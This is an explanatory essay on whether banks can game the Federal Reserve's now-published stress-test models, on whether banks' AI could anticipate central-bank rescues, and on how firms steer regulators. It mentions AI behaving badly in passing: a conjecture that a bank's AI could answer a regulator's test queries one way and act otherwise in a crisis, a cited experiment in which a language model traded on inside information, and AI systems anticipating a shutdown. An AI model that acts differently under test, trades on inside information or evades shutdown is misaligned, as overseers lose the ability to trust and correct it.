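A firm has less need to forecast a regulator that publishes its methods. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the full models behind its annual stress tests of large American banks. It had previously described them only in part. The test results help to set how much capital each bank must hold, so a bank can now work out in advance how a change in its business would affect its requirement. Supporters of the change say it treats banks fairly. The one board member who voted against it expects banks to game the tests.

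### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested or left in the business, and it absorbs losses first. Regulators divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, to get the capital ratio.

Each test starts with a scenario in which a severe recession sets the paths of 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices. The Fed combines it with detailed data that banks report on their loans and securities. Twenty-one models then project each bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal that opened the tests to the public. For most types of loan, the projected loss is the amount owed, times the probability that borrowers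 default, times the share of the defaulted debt that the bank fails to recover. If a bank has lent $100 billion, and the models expect 10% of it to default and half of that to be lost, the projected loss is $5 billion.

Banks with large trading businesses also face a "global market shock", a sudden jump in prices and interest rates that the Fed applies to the positions they held on a single date. The Fed assumes each bank keeps the same amount of assets throughout the recession, so no bank can improve its result by planning to lend less.

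The Fed turns the projection into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. Write $r_0$ for the bank's capital ratio at the start, $r_{\min}$ for the lowest ratio in the projection, $D$ for a year of planned dividends and $W$ for risk-weighted assets. The buffer is

$$(r_0 - r_{\min}) + \frac{D}{W},$$

with a minimum of 2.5%. The bank must hold this on top of a basic requirement of 4.5%, and the largest banks face a further surcharge. A bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

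Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the projection, its capital falls by $25 billion, which lowers the ratio to 9.5%. It also plans to pay $6 billion in dividends, or 0.6% of risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 2.5-point fall in the ratio plus the 0.6% for dividends, or 3.1%.

Now suppose the bank replaces the $100 billion of loans that the models predict will lose $5 billion with other loans that they predict will lose $3 billion. The buffer falls to 2.9%, and the bank needs $2 billion less capital. If the models are right about the new loans, the bank has become safer and deserves the lower requirement. But if the new loans would actually lose $6 billion in a recession, the swap is gaming, even though the bank reported every figure truthfully, because it leaves the bank riskier and with less capital to cover its losses.

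### Could banks already predict the results?

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that the losses the Fed projected in its 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated across the banks that took both. They argued that the tests were becoming more predictable and perhaps therefore less informative. A bank could have made a good guess at its 2014 projected losses from its 2013 results, without seeing the Fed's equations.

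Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because a bank with more loans will have larger dollar losses every year and both scenarios described similar deep recessions. A high correlation is also compatible with the large swings in capital requirements that banks complain about. If a harsher scenario raised every bank's losses by 10%, the correlation would be perfect, but the net loss of a bank that had expected $40 billion of losses and $15 billion of income would rise from $25 billion to $29 billion, or 16%.

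More importantly, a bank that wants to game the test needs to know how its result would change if it held different assets, and it can't work that out from last year's total. The Fed had published some clues since 2019, including the main variables in each model and loss rates for some hypothetical portfolios. With the equations, a bank can calculate the result for any portfolio using ordinary software.

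AI could matter more while the Fed's models are secret. A bank could train a system to approximate them using its own results, the data behind those results, and its rivals' published results. It is unclear how close the approximation would be, but the banks with the most data and modelling staff would presumably get closest. Secrecy therefore probably does least to stop the largest banks from gaming the tests, and their failure would do the most damage.

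### How the models became public

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its stress-test models and scenarios to comment. Banking and business groups sued the next day. In a statement included in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they accused the Fed of violating due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires federal agencies to consult the public before adopting a rule. In May 2025 the two sides paused the case after the Fed promised new measures by the end of September, as Risk.net reported in *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

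The board voted for the proposal on 24 October 2025, with only Governor Michael Barr dissenting (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). It put the full description of the models online at the same time, before anyone could comment on whether to publish them. On 30 September 2026 the board adopted the final rules by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr again dissenting. The final rules largely follow the proposal, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

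The description of the models includes their equations, variables and coefficients, the assumptions behind them, their known limitations, and the alternatives that the Fed considered. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) set out the main dates in the proposal, which produce this yearly cycle:

| Date | What happens | Can the public comment? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | The Fed fixes the balance sheets it will test | No |
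| By 15 October | It publishes the proposed scenarios | Yes, for at least 30 days |
| By 15 February | It publishes the final scenarios | No |
| By 15 May | It publishes the full models and lists any changes | Only on material changes, before it uses them |
| By 30 June | It publishes the results | No |

The Fed has to publish any material change to a model, invite comments and answer the substantive ones before using the changed model in a test. It can make technical changes without doing this. When it made the proposal, the Fed was still keeping the results of its internal checks on the models private.

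Under the second rule, the Fed will average each bank's last two results when setting its buffer, starting in 2028. Bao reports that the Fed expects this and the other changes to roughly halve the year-to-year swings in requirements. Averaging does little to discourage gaming, because a bank that artificially improves its result in one year still gets the full benefit, half that year and half the next.

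### What Barr expects banks to do

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the Fed's published models underestimate. He also expected banks to do more "window dressing", making their balance sheets look safer around the test date, and to use temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks chose the same assets, a single mistake in the models could weaken them all at once.

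Barr thinks the comment process will also push requirements down, because banks will object where a model is too harsh but not where it is too lenient. He expects the models to fall behind as banks invent new products, because each material change needs a public consultation.

Barr pointed out that the revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 stress test. The Fed chose those revisions before banks had seen the models, so the increase isn't evidence of gaming. The Fed's board also expected a revised model of banks' income to offset most of the effect. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the income model relies on estimates from the industry, which banks would have a reason to make optimistic.

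Some evidence suggests that banks adjusted to the stress tests even when the models were secret. Cornett and colleagues found in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020) that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when a test began, which they could do because they knew the date, and that this reversed in later quarters. The Fed cites the study in its proposal as a sign that banks may window-dress more once they know which assets the models treat harshly.

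*Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2019) found that the largest banks' portfolios had become more alike since the tests began. Banks that did badly tended to make their portfolios more like those of banks that did well. This made individual banks more diversified, which is good for each of them, but they diversified in the same way. Publishing the models could strengthen that tendency, although the study shows that keeping them secret did not prevent it.

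A better precedent for full disclosure is the stress test that US regulators applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. Their regulator wrote its models into a public regulation. The companies kept passing, and the government had to take control of both in September 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) attribute the test's failure mainly to the regulator leaving its equations unchanged while the mortgage market changed, and to a house-price scenario that was too mild. The case therefore supports Barr's fear of models that stop evolving more than his fear of gaming.

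Barr would prefer to stop setting banks' capital requirements by a formula based on stress-test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then gain less by gaming the tests, but their requirements would probably depend more on officials' judgement and be harder to predict.

### Why the majority published anyway

Vice Chair Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's supervision of banks, and Governor Christopher Waller explained their votes in statements. Bowman (2025) described a system with limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal. A bank could find that it needed billions of dollars more capital without being able to see why. She thought due process required disclosure. Waller (2025) stressed accountability and the chance for outsiders to improve the models.

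Outsiders can find mistakes in the Fed's projections. In August 2024 the Fed lowered Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% after the bank challenged how it had treated some past expenses. The case weakens Bowman's claim that banks had no meaningful appeal, but it also shows that banks are well placed to notice some of the Fed's errors. Researchers with no stake in the result can now look for errors that favor banks. They can identify assets whose risks the models understate and watch whether banks are buying them, which would partly answer Barr's worry about one-sided comments.

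Leitner and Williams (2023) showed in a theoretical paper, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, that hiding a regulator's stress-test model deters gaming but can also deter useful investment. A bank that doesn't know how the regulator will treat a new kind of loan may avoid it, even if the loan is sound. They found that secrecy can be worse than disclosure when the regulator can adjust the standard for passing and is uncertain enough about the banks it tests.

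The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and joined the lawsuit, thinks the fears of gaming are overstated. In support of that view, regulators have long published the risk weights that decide how much each asset counts in the basic capital ratio, and few people would want those kept secret. Banks also have to meet limits on total borrowing that ignore how risky their assets are, and examiners can see what they hold. But risk weights also support the worry about gaming, because before 2008 many banks bought large amounts of highly rated mortgage securities with low risk weights, and lost heavily when the ratings proved wrong.

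The Fed acknowledged in its proposal that disclosure could make it easier for banks to "optimize their exposures", and that risks could build up where its models miss them. It concluded that the benefits justified the drawbacks but, as Barr complained, did not try to estimate how far gaming would lower capital. Both sides are therefore relying on judgement about the size of the problem.

### The Fed's defence against gaming

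The Fed's main defence is to test balance sheets that predate the published scenarios. Its proposal moves the balance sheet date from 31 December to 30 September, because publishing proposed scenarios in October would otherwise give banks more than two months to adjust. The tested balance sheets would then be three months older. Banks did have that time in the 2026 test, when the Fed published proposed scenarios in October 2025 and still used year-end balance sheets. However, the 2026 results did not set new requirements, because the Federal Reserve (2026) decided in February 2026 to keep the existing buffers until 2027.

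The Fed also proposed to pick the date of the global market shock from a full year rather than a five-month window. A bank that wanted to be sure of having temporary hedges in place on that date would have to pay for them for 12 months instead of five. According to Bao, the final rules also put banks through two market shocks and count the larger loss. A hedge that pays off in one shock may be useless in the other.

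These measures should work well against short-lived tricks but less well against lasting changes in what a bank holds. A bank that reads the models in May can shift its lending before 30 September, and most of the equations will probably still apply in the next test. It can also guess much of the next scenario, because the Fed now publishes guides for it. Under one guide, the dollar rises by 15% against the euro and the pound, and the Fed can vary that by up to 10 points either way. The old secrecy made such a strategy harder to design, and the new calendar includes no similar obstacle.

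The Fed could change a model once banks have exploited it. But it would first have to notice the shift, draft a change, consult the public and answer the comments, and banks would keep earning money from the favoured assets in the meantime. The amount of gaming under the new system may depend mostly on how long this takes.

### When does secrecy help?

The banks' argument has a long history outside finance. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that government should follow rules announced in advance, which allow people "to foresee with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers". The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules hidden from the people they bind fail as law. On this view, a good legal system should make officials' decisions easy to predict, so that firms can plan accordingly and officials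 have less room to favour friends or punish critics.

American law on public records follows this principle but makes an exception for enforcement. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies must publish staff manuals and instructions that affect the public. They may withhold guidelines for law-enforcement investigations or prosecutions if publishing them "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". They may also withhold investigative techniques, though courts have disagreed about whether they must show the same risk to do so.

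A federal appeals court applied the exception broadly in 2009. The law firm Mayer Brown had asked the Internal Revenue Service for its guidelines on settling with companies that had used a certain kind of tax shelter. The court let the agency keep them secret because companies could use them to decide whether a similar shelter was worth the risk. Firms could have learned the cost of getting caught from the guidelines and used it in the expected-value calculation they make when anticipating a regulator.

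Agencies have an incentive to overstate this argument, since secrecy also spares them criticism. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that disclosure leads to harmful gaming in a narrower range of cases than decision-makers tend to claim. For such gaming to occur, people must be able to change what the system measures without changing the quality it is supposed to detect, and must find it worthwhile to do so. If a lender published a rule that rewarded borrowers for paying bills on time, borrowers could improve their scores only by paying on time, which is what the lender wants.

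The stress tests contain measures of both kinds. One input to the mortgage models is the size of each loan relative to the value of the house. A bank can improve it by lending less against each house, which reduces its likely losses, so publishing that part of the model does little harm. By contrast, hedges bought for the test date are cheap to add and remove, and they leave the bank as risky as before for the rest of the year. Cofone and Strandburg's argument supports deciding model by model whether to disclose, but the Fed published all 21 models.

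*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) treats gaming as a series of moves in which people and an algorithm's designer keep adapting to each other. On this view, disclosure is less dangerous when the designer can respond quickly. The Fed publishes in detail and revises slowly, which is riskier than doing either alone. A regulator that published its models but could replace one within weeks would give banks less time to profit from its mistakes.

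### Publishing the standard or the choice of whom to check

The arguments for openness apply most strongly to the standard firms must meet. A restaurant can't keep food at a safe temperature if the regulator won't say what that temperature is, and a bank can't fairly challenge a capital requirement if it can't see the calculation. Announcing which restaurant an inspector will visit doesn't help managers understand the rules, and it lets the other restaurants know they can relax. Such an announcement can still be worthwhile when an agency has too few inspectors to deter everyone, as with Lazear's speeding patrols, but fairness doesn't require it.

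The stress tests mostly avoid this problem because the Fed has no list of targets to protect. It tests all the largest banks every year and most of the others every two years. The closest thing to such a list is the date of the global market shock, which the Fed made harder to predict while publishing almost everything else.

In the United States, Congress publishes the tax code and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes long explanations of it, but the law lets the IRS keep secret the standards it uses to pick returns for audit. The IRS has long scored returns with a confidential formula. A firm that advised enough taxpayers could train a model on which of them were audited and recover part of that formula, so secrecy alone may not protect it for long. The IRS also audits some returns at random, partly to keep the formula up to date, and no model can predict which ones.

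## Could banks' AI anticipate a central bank's response to a crisis?

Central banks are usually vague about whom they would rescue in a financial crisis. This constructive ambiguity gives banks a reason to be careful, because they can't count on help. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that banks' AI systems will act on a guess about the rescue anyway. A system that underestimates the help may start selling at the first sign of trouble, which could turn the trouble into a crisis. If the system predicts generous help, the bank has a reason to take more risk beforehand.

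### Run or stay

According to Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a bank tries to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day a shock threatens the whole system and the bank cares most about survival. It can then stay, by holding its assets or buying what others are selling, or run, by selling, calling in loans and withdrawing funding.

If a bank is going to pull out in a crisis, it should do so early. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank pulled out first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

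Each bank's best move therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two banks hold the same bonds when a shock hits, and face these losses in billions of dollars:

| | Bank B stays | Bank B runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A stays** | A loses 0, B loses 0 | A loses 10, B loses 2 |
| **Bank A runs** | A loses 2, B loses 10 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

If A is sure whether B will stay or run, A should do the same. If A is unsure and puts the chance of B running at $p$, staying costs A $10p$ on average and running costs $2 + 4p$, so running is cheaper once $p$ is above one third.

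Now add a central bank that may lend to a bank that stays while the other runs, which would cut its loss from 10 to 3. If A puts the chance of this help at $r$, staying costs $(10 - 7r)p$ on average. As long as $r$ is below about 57%, A should run when

$$p > \frac{2}{6 - 7r}.$$

If A puts the chance of help above 57%, it should never run. Suppose A thinks B is as likely to run as to stay. If A puts the chance of help at 50%, it stays, because it would need to be more than 80% sure that B will run. If A puts the chance of help at 10%, the threshold drops to 38%, so it runs, even though the bonds and the shock are the same.

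Danielsson's own version of this choice compares running with staying, both in a crisis and outside one, but does not include a central bank. Danielsson and Uthemann describe the central bank's role in words. They expect a bank's AI to account for the likely official response, and think it may act early to protect the bank if it judges that the authorities are unprepared.

### Why similar systems may choose alike

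The two banks can settle on both staying or both running, and the table doesn't determine which. Danielsson expects most institutions to end up using the same few AI models and buying data from the same few suppliers, such as Bloomberg and S&P. Their systems would then tend to detect the same danger at the same time. People making these decisions disagree more, so some buy while others sell, and the price falls less.

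The systems can also coordinate without communicating. When one sells, the price drops, and the others treat the drop as evidence that they should sell too. This is legal, and the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) sees no way for the authorities to prevent it. Similar systems could make matters worse even before anyone sells. If A's managers know that B uses the same model and data, they can take a recommendation to run as a good sign that B has just received the same advice, which pushes $p$ towards 1.

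If the AI systems all stay in the market instead, they quickly absorb the shock. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises more violent, with events that once took days or weeks happening in minutes or hours. They worry that central banks will see the calm days and conclude that AI is making the financial system safer.

### When expecting a rescue rewards risk

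Expecting help stops a run in the first example, but it can also encourage the risks that lead to one. Suppose each bank chooses between safe assets, which earn 4 a year, and risky ones, which earn 10 in a normal year and lose 30 in a crisis. Suppose also that a crisis comes one year in five. Without a rescue, the risky assets earn $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$ a year on average, so both banks choose the safe assets.

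Now suppose the central bank would let one bank fail but would step in if both were in trouble, limiting each bank's loss to 5. If both take the risk, each earns $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$ on average.

| | Bank B plays safe | Bank B takes risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A plays safe** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 4, B earns 2 |
| **Bank A takes risk** | A earns 2, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

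Taking risk is now A's best choice if it expects B to do the same. If the central bank would rescue even a single bank, taking risk would be A's best choice whatever B did. The rescue doesn't have to be certain. When both banks take the risk, each gets an average of $2 + 5r$, where $r$ is the chance of rescue, and this beats the safe 4 once $r$ is above 40%. If rescue is certain, the two banks together gain 6 a year compared with playing safe, while the rescue costs the public 10 a year on average.

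Much depends on who benefits from the rescue. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US authorities protected all its depositors, but its shareholders lost everything and its managers lost their jobs. Shareholders who expected that treatment would still count the full loss of 30. But rescuing one bank's depositors can also calm the market for bonds that other banks hold, which benefits those banks' shareholders. In *The global financial system in 2026*, Danielsson (2026) takes the case as a sign that the authorities now fight every crisis. He compares this to the old American policy of putting out every forest fire, which let undergrowth build up until some fires were too big to stop.

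### Could an AI system learn what the authorities will do?

Danielsson and Uthemann themselves raise a serious objection to the idea that AI can foresee a rescue. Past crises offer little to learn from because they are rare and because regulators try to fix whatever caused the last one. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* cites figures from a crisis database in which a typical rich country has a crisis in only one year out of 43. Nobody can observe how the authorities react to extreme stress until it happens, and their reaction will depend on politicians and central-bank governors who may not yet be in office.

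Past rescues can mislead an AI system because each one changes what banks expect and how they behave. The authorities therefore face a different situation next time and may respond differently. The system is then least reliable when the decision matters most, which Danielsson and Uthemann call "wrong-way risk".

This is a good reason to doubt that banks' AI will predict rescues accurately, but it is less reassuring about runs, because a bank can act just as quickly on a bad forecast. In the first example, A's decision depends only on its own estimate of $r$. If its system wrongly estimates the chance of help at 10%, A runs even though the central bank was ready to lend.

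Predicting whether some help will come may also be easier than the objection implies. After Silicon Valley Bank's failure, a system could reasonably expect some form of rescue for a large bank. The terms, the timing and who would be left out would be harder to predict, and these details determine whether a bank that stays loses 3 or 10.

### Lending that triggers itself

Central banks now decide on most emergency lending case by case, sometimes in committee. Danielsson and Uthemann think this will be too slow for a crisis that unfolds in minutes or hours. They suggest that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when chosen market indicators reach set levels. Borrowers, perhaps including large non-bank institutions, would put up collateral worth more than the loan. The difference, as a share of the collateral's value, is called a haircut. With a 20% haircut, bonds worth $100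 million secure a loan of $80 million.

A credible promise of this kind pushes $r$ towards 1, so in the first example neither bank would run and the central bank might never have to lend. Danielsson (2025) similarly argues in *AI and financial stability* that if banks' systems can reliably predict that the central bank will intervene once prices have fallen by a certain amount, they gain nothing from strategies that pay off only if prices fall further.

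He thinks a well-designed facility would keep moral hazard low, meaning it would give banks little extra reason to take risks. But he warns that a poorly designed one could be gamed. For example, if a 10% fall in prices triggered the lending, a fund could buy assets that lose money only in deeper falls and treat the central bank as free insurance. Or, when prices were already down 9%, it could sell a little more to push them down to the trigger.

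Collateral rules and haircuts make such strategies less attractive, but there is a limit to how strict they can be. In the second example, risk-taking stops paying only if a rescued bank still loses more than 20 of the original 30. Terms that harsh might do little to persuade a frightened bank to stay.

### The central bank's own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann also want the authorities to build AI systems that watch for weaknesses, test possible interventions and, in an emergency, carry out the best one, automatically or under human supervision. Several authorities could use a technique called federated learning to train such a system together without pooling their confidential data. Each would train on its own records and share only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

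Such a system would need information on how banks would react, so the third proposal is a direct link between the authorities' AI and the banks'. A central bank could ask each bank's system what it would do if bond prices fell by 5%, then by 10%, and find the size of fall at which all the banks would sell. It could then repeat the questions assuming a lending facility was in place. The Systemic Risk Centre sees a partial precedent in a 2024 Bank of England exercise, in which firms could adjust their strategies as a simulated shock developed.

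Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann had already warned in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2019) that a regulator's AI could be easier to exploit than its staff. If firms can query it every few seconds, they can map its responses in detail. The regulator could make some responses random, but regulators are legally expected to be consistent and fair. Human officials are less predictable even without deliberate randomness, especially in a crisis, when politics and personal judgement affect their decisions. The authors have therefore warned that two of the three proposals, automatic lending and the authorities' own AI, could be gamed.

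The links may have the same weakness, though this is conjecture. A bank's system could indicate in a test that it would not sell, then sell in a real crisis, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during emissions tests. A bank could also learn what worries the central bank from the central bank's questions.

Danielsson expects most authorities to buy their AI and rely on the same few models as the banks, because they can't afford to match the banks. Everyone would then miss any danger that those models missed, and agreement between the central bank's system and the banks' would look like confirmation that all was well. Switching the systems off in an emergency may not help much. The 2019 paper called for a kill switch on any AI in charge of regulation, but by late 2025 Danielsson was warning that a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevented, and that AI systems might anticipate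 it.

### Forecasting fire sales

A central bank could use AI to forecast which assets banks and funds will have to sell at low prices in a crisis. Such forced selling is called a fire sale. Clayton and Coppola (2025) titled their paper *Financial Regulation and AI: A Faustian Bargain?* because an AI model may forecast fire sales well without predicting how an intervention would affect them.

In their theory, financial firms first choose what to hold. A shock then forces some of them to sell to buyers who value the assets less, and each sale lowers the price for everyone. The regulator can discourage sales of particular assets, for example with a tax. Simplified to a single asset, the best tax is

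$$\tau = \frac{k \times L}{c},$$

where $L$ is the amount that firms are expected to sell without the tax, $k$ is how strongly the tax is expected to raise the price, and $c$ is the cost of interfering with firms' choices. A forecasting model improves the estimate of $L$ but may say nothing about $k$.

An accurate forecast can still lead a regulator to a poor decision. Suppose the model correctly predicts that firms will sell $100 billion of one bond and $50 billion of another, but the same tax would raise the second bond's price four times as much. If the costs are equal, the regulator should tax the second bond twice as much as the first. A regulator who used only the sales forecast would tax the first bond twice as much as the second.

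The regulator also has to consider how firms will act before it intervenes. If firms expect a tax on selling an asset, they will tend to hold less of it, which makes a fire sale less likely. But if they expect the intervention to support the asset's price, they will tend to hold more. Clayton and Coppola find that this second effect can be especially strong when the regulator can't reach everyone who holds the asset. Paying firms to keep assets, as regulators do in many real bailouts, gives them another reason to buy.

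Still, the paper is more favourable to AI than its subtitle suggests. A model that only forecasts can still make society better off if the regulator already knows roughly what its intervention will do. The extra temptation from a subsidy depends on the subsidy's expected size, so a model that helps the regulator target the same average subsidy more precisely doesn't increase the temptation. The 2026 version's title no longer mentions a Faustian bargain. Clayton and Coppola (2026), in *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, conclude that better forecasts improve welfare even when firms adapt to how the regulator uses them.

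They tested the forecasting part on real data. The 2025 version of their model learned from investors' quarterly holdings and predicted the pattern of future trades with nearly 30% accuracy, which they consider strong. It also made good predictions of trading during the 2020 Covid crash after training only on earlier data, so data leakage can't explain that result. The 2026 version covers nearly $40 trillion held by institutions other than banks. In periods of stress, it explained more than ten times as much of the variation in returns between assets as traditional methods did.

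These results weaken the claim that AI can learn little about crises from ordinary times. However, they concern what investors sell, which depends partly on what they already own. A rescue depends on what a few officials decide, and data on investors' holdings don't show that.

The theory also assumes that each firm expects an intervention and adjusts its holdings, but takes the regulator's choice of model as given. A large bank might instead try to influence that choice. Coppola told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that investors could move their risk to a part of the financial system that is "more invisible to the regulator". The regulator's forecasts would then become less accurate because it was using them.

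### Evidence from markets and central banks

Traders who use similar strategies can make a fall in prices worse. Automated selling contributed to the stock-market crash of October 1987, and in August 2007 several funds that used the same mathematical strategies sold at the same time. Neither case required modern AI or shows a system acting on a forecast of official help. The experiment in which a language model traded on inside information did not involve a central bank or a crisis.

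Danielsson says that banks' treasury departments, which manage their cash and funding, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. A decision to run would begin in these departments, but he gives no figures for how much their AI systems decide without a person's approval. AI may also make banks safer. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the European Systemic Risk Board, count better risk management among its potential benefits.

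The consensus among central bankers at the European Central Bank's annual conference in Sintra was that AI could cause problems they can't yet imagine, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). Their concern isn't evidence that banks' AI can anticipate a rescue.

The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) reports that Japanese authorities have checked with major institutions about their readiness for AI-driven cyberattacks. It recommends exercises across the financial system that include AI scenarios. A central bank could use such an exercise to test the argument about rescues. It would connect banks' actual treasury systems to a simulated shock and run the simulation twice, once with a promise of automatic lending and once without, to see whether the promise changed how soon the banks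 sold assets.

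## Can firms steer a regulator whose decisions they can predict?

A bank that sells because it expects no rescue takes the central bank's policy as given. But a firm that can predict a regulator's decision can also work out what would change it. The firm could change the market that the regulator oversees, improve its conduct just enough to avoid a new rule, fill the public record with its own arguments, or tailor its filings to the software that officials use to read them. Most real cases so far are lobbying campaigns, and AI's role in them is often unclear.

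### A new AI model that nobody uses

A regulator that has chosen the best rules for today's technology may have to choose again when the technology changes. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that releasing another language model in simulated markets can change the regulator's rules and move money from one side to the other, even if nobody uses the new model.

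In their set-up, two traders called Alice and Bob each pick a language model to deal on their behalf. In the bargaining version, the models take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which loses value with each round of delay. The regulator decides whether each side knows how patient the other is, whether the models can send messages along with their offers, and whether there is a limit of 12 rounds. For each possible set of rules, it works out which models Alice and Bob would settle on, meaning a pair from which neither would gain by switching alone. It then picks the rules that produce the fairest result. If Alice receives a share $p$ of the money, fairness is

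$$1 - 4(p - 0.5)^2,$$

so an equal split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. In other versions the traders negotiate a sale or one tries to persuade the other to buy, and the regulator may aim for efficiency instead.

In one bargaining example, Alice and Bob start with four models to choose from, and the fairest rules keep each side's patience private. Alice then releases a fifth model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bob can use too.

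| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After the release, under the old rules | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After the release, under the new rules | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and Bob would lose a fifth of his payoff. To prevent this, the regulator makes both sides' patience public. Alice and Bob then choose two of the original models, but Alice still ends up better off than before the new one was available, and Bob worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. Bob would have done even worse if the regulator had kept the old rules, so changing them was not a mistake.

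Shapira and colleagues tested every combination of 13 models, which gave more than 50,000 releases for each type of game and each regulatory goal. Many releases helped one trader and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules and nobody used the new model. Allowing the regulator to ban one model made such cases more common, raising their share from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games with a fairness goal. The regulator sometimes got a higher score by banning a different model and changing the rules as well, so it did not always ban the new one. Such cases became rarer again once the regulator could ban many models.

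These figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice. The 50,000 comparisons are far from independent, because they reuse the same 13 models, all from early 2025 or before. The simulated regulator also knows every payoff and will rewrite its rules for a gain in fairness of 0.014, while a real agency might spend months consulting the public first. No one in the simulation chose which model to release, so the count includes releases that would have hurt the firm releasing the model. To do this on purpose, a firm would have to predict how the regulator ranks the possible sets of rules. That would be easier if the regulator published its formula, as the Federal Reserve has done for its stress tests.

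### Cleaning up just enough

Firms have a much older way to influence rules, which is to act before the government does. An official of the American trade association for home appliances once said that the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government". *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper that the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000, contains the classic economic model of this strategy. It shows how an industry can prevent a rule by voluntarily doing part of what the rule would require, and why the public may still be better off.

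The model has three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a stricter rule, which takes time and money. If they do, the firms lobby against them and the government sets a rule somewhere in between. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. The firms work backwards from the later stages to find the smallest voluntary cut that will keep consumers from campaigning. If $V$ is the voluntary cut, $T(V)$ the total cut that consumers could win by campaigning after it, $C$ the cost of the campaign and $U$ the value of a cut to consumers, they stay at home when

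$$U(V) \ge U(T(V)) - C.$$

Suppose cutting one unit of pollution is worth 10 to the public and costs the industry 8. If the industry doesn't act first, the public spends 30 on a campaign and wins a rule that cuts ten units, for a net gain of 70. The industry spends 80 on the cut and 15 on lobbying, or 95 in total.

Now suppose the industry voluntarily cuts eight units. The public could still spend 30 on a campaign, but that would raise the total cut only to 11 units. The public would be left with 110 − 30 = 80, which is what it already has, so it doesn't campaign. The industry pays 64 instead of 95, and the public gains 80 instead of 70. There is more pollution than under the rule, but the public saves the cost of campaigning.

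Maxwell and colleagues prove that both sides gain in this way whenever the industry pre-empts a rule, as long as each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. But they compare pre-emption with a political fight that already favours the industry, because consumers are numerous and each is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. The resulting rule is weaker than it should be, and pre-emption can leave even more pollution than that rule would. In the example, cutting each further unit of pollution would still be worth more than it costs.

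The public does badly when campaigns are too expensive to threaten the industry. In the example, the public would never start a campaign that cost more than 100, so the industry would cut nothing. The result also depends on firms keeping their promises. The model treats voluntary cuts as binding, as when a firm builds cleaner equipment, but a firm that only makes a pledge can drop it once the campaigners have disbanded.

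There is some evidence that firms respond to the threat of regulation. From 1987, American manufacturers had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 of these that the government did not otherwise regulate, and found that total releases fell by 40% in five years. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. However, there are no figures from before 1987 for comparison, and firms may have feared bad publicity or lawsuits as well as new rules. It is also unclear from the data whether the cuts prevented a rule.

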